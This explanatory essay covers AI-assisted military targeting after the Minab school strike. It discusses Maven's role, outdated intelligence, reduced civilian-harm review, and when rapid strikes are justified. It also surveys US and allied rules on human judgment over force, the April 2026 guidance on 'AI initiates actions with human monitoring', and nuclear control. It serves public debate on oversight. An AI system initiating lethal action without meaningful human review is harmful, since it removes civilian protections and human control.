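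The findings known so far come from more than two dozen current and former officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The school's site had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed a wall between the school and the compound by 2017, and a football field and children's markings by 2018.

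An analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the record never reached the people preparing targets because it was in a system not connected to the main database.

The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff expected it to catch outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess danger to civilians, and nobody from those teams had reviewed the Minab site. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data, and there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The company has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

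It is hard to say how much the software contributed. Staff using paper files would also have missed a warning in another system, just as the planners who bombed the Chinese embassy in 1999 missed that it had moved. Officials say the staff wrongly believed the software was checking the age of the evidence, and the schedule no longer left time for the checks that people used to make.

A civilian approver with five minutes and the same database would probably have approved this strike. The record described a military site belonging to a force the government had decided to attack, so the site would have fallen within an approved category, and an estimate of civilian deaths based on that record might well have been below any threshold. With a recent photograph, the approver might have caught the error in those five minutes. Targeting officials reportedly used images about seven years old, and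 a program can easily hold back for review every building that nobody has looked at for a year. That would be a good use of machine speed because it directs reviewers' time to the doubtful cases.

A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, the body behind the mission's report.

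### Which targets cannot wait

Missile defense is the clearest case for speed. When hundreds of drones and missiles arrive within a few hours, people cannot choose an interceptor for each one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that American Patriot and Aegis air defenses have been able to engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically since the 1980s, once operators activate that mode. People make the political judgment earlier, when they decide where the system may run automatically and what counts as a threat. Even so, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen.

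Fleeting targets are the next best case. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes the retired general David Deptula, who ran air operations early in the Afghan war. He says every bomb then needed approval from the four-star general in charge of the region, and that the rules made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He also says that in 2015, approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He blames policy restrictions, not a lack of intelligence or technology. A faster computer would not have helped unless officials had also accepted more risk.

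Whether to wait depends on what a target loses by tomorrow. Suppose a review takes a day and catches half of the 2 percent of targets that are wrong. Suppose also that the government considers a strike on a wrong target five times as bad as an ordinary strike is useful. The expected benefit of reviewing one target is then

0.02 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.05,

or 5 percent of the value of an ordinary strike. A mobile launcher that will probably have driven off by tomorrow loses far more than that, so commanders need authority to attack it at once. A bridge loses almost nothing. The figure of five is a political weight, and a government that worried more about schools would wait longer.

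The military replies that delay makes planned strikes less effective as a group, even if any one of them could wait. Hitting air defenses and command posts on the same night protects the crews who follow, and a slow start gives the enemy time to disperse, as North Vietnam did. This justifies striking quickly once a war begins, but it is a weaker reason for reviewing targets quickly, because staffs can review fixed targets beforehand. One person could spend five minutes on each of 1,000 targets in about 83 hours, and American planners had been preparing for a war with Iran for years. Somebody would still have to recheck the list shortly before the attack, but only for changes.

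The third argument is that an opponent may delegate to machines. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The text suggests that the speed of future war and rivals' advances may require "completely autonomous systems". That may be true of fights between artillery batteries or drones, where the slower side loses its weapons. The argument does not extend to fixed targets such as bridges and ministries, because an enemy's software does not make them any harder to hit a week later.

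Deptula expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China. Reviewing 10,000 targets for five minutes each would take more than 80 people working ten-hour days. He thinks tools for protecting civilians would matter less in such a war, and gives the example of the commander of China's rocket forces, who would be in a deep bunker far from any civilians. But those forces control nuclear missiles, and Beijing might read an attack on their commander as the start of an attempt to disarm China. A president should therefore decide on that target personally, even if the expected number of civilian deaths is zero.

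### What the rules require

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the 2012 version left the phrase undefined. The Pentagon said the 2023 version clarified the policy, including which autonomous weapons need an extra senior review before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials could still waive some of those reviews.

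Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. A commentary in Small Wars Journal suggested that the update might relax the standard for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. The memorandum also bars companies from making material changes to military AI systems without the government's knowledge and approval, which would help if a supplier's update altered how an AI planner ranks its options.

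The directive concerns weapons, so it does little about planning software. Its extra review is for weapons that select targets themselves, and the missiles that hit Minab flew to a place that people had approved. The directive also calls for the judgment of commanders and operators, so a captain's approval of a strike satisfies it even if no civilian has seen the target or the category it belongs to.

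The April targeting guidance addresses the problem more directly. It describes a future shift from systems in which a human starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which comes close to a veto by exception. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

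Congress has mostly asked for information. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to tell lawmakers when it waives the directive. A House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would make the Pentagon hand over the Minab report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has a similar requirement for other investigations of civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on the final text in October. These measures would give Congress some review after a strike but would not require anyone to approve it beforehand.

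Other governments and NATO use equally vague terms. The Cove describes the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these standards sets a minimum review time, a maximum number of targets per reviewer, or a rule about which decisions must go to an elected official. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move toward negotiating an agreement on autonomous weapons, but there is still no treaty.

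Governments have been more definite about nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. In the defense act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress stated a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

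A binding American version of the 2022 promise may have lapsed. Guidance that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Trump's June memorandum rescinded both. The new policy and classified annex that Trump ordered may restore the ban. If they don't, the 2022 promise still covers the advice a president receives, but nobody can enforce it. Even with people involved at every step, a president with a few minutes to respond to a warning could have full control of the decision but still be choosing from options that software had selected and ranked.
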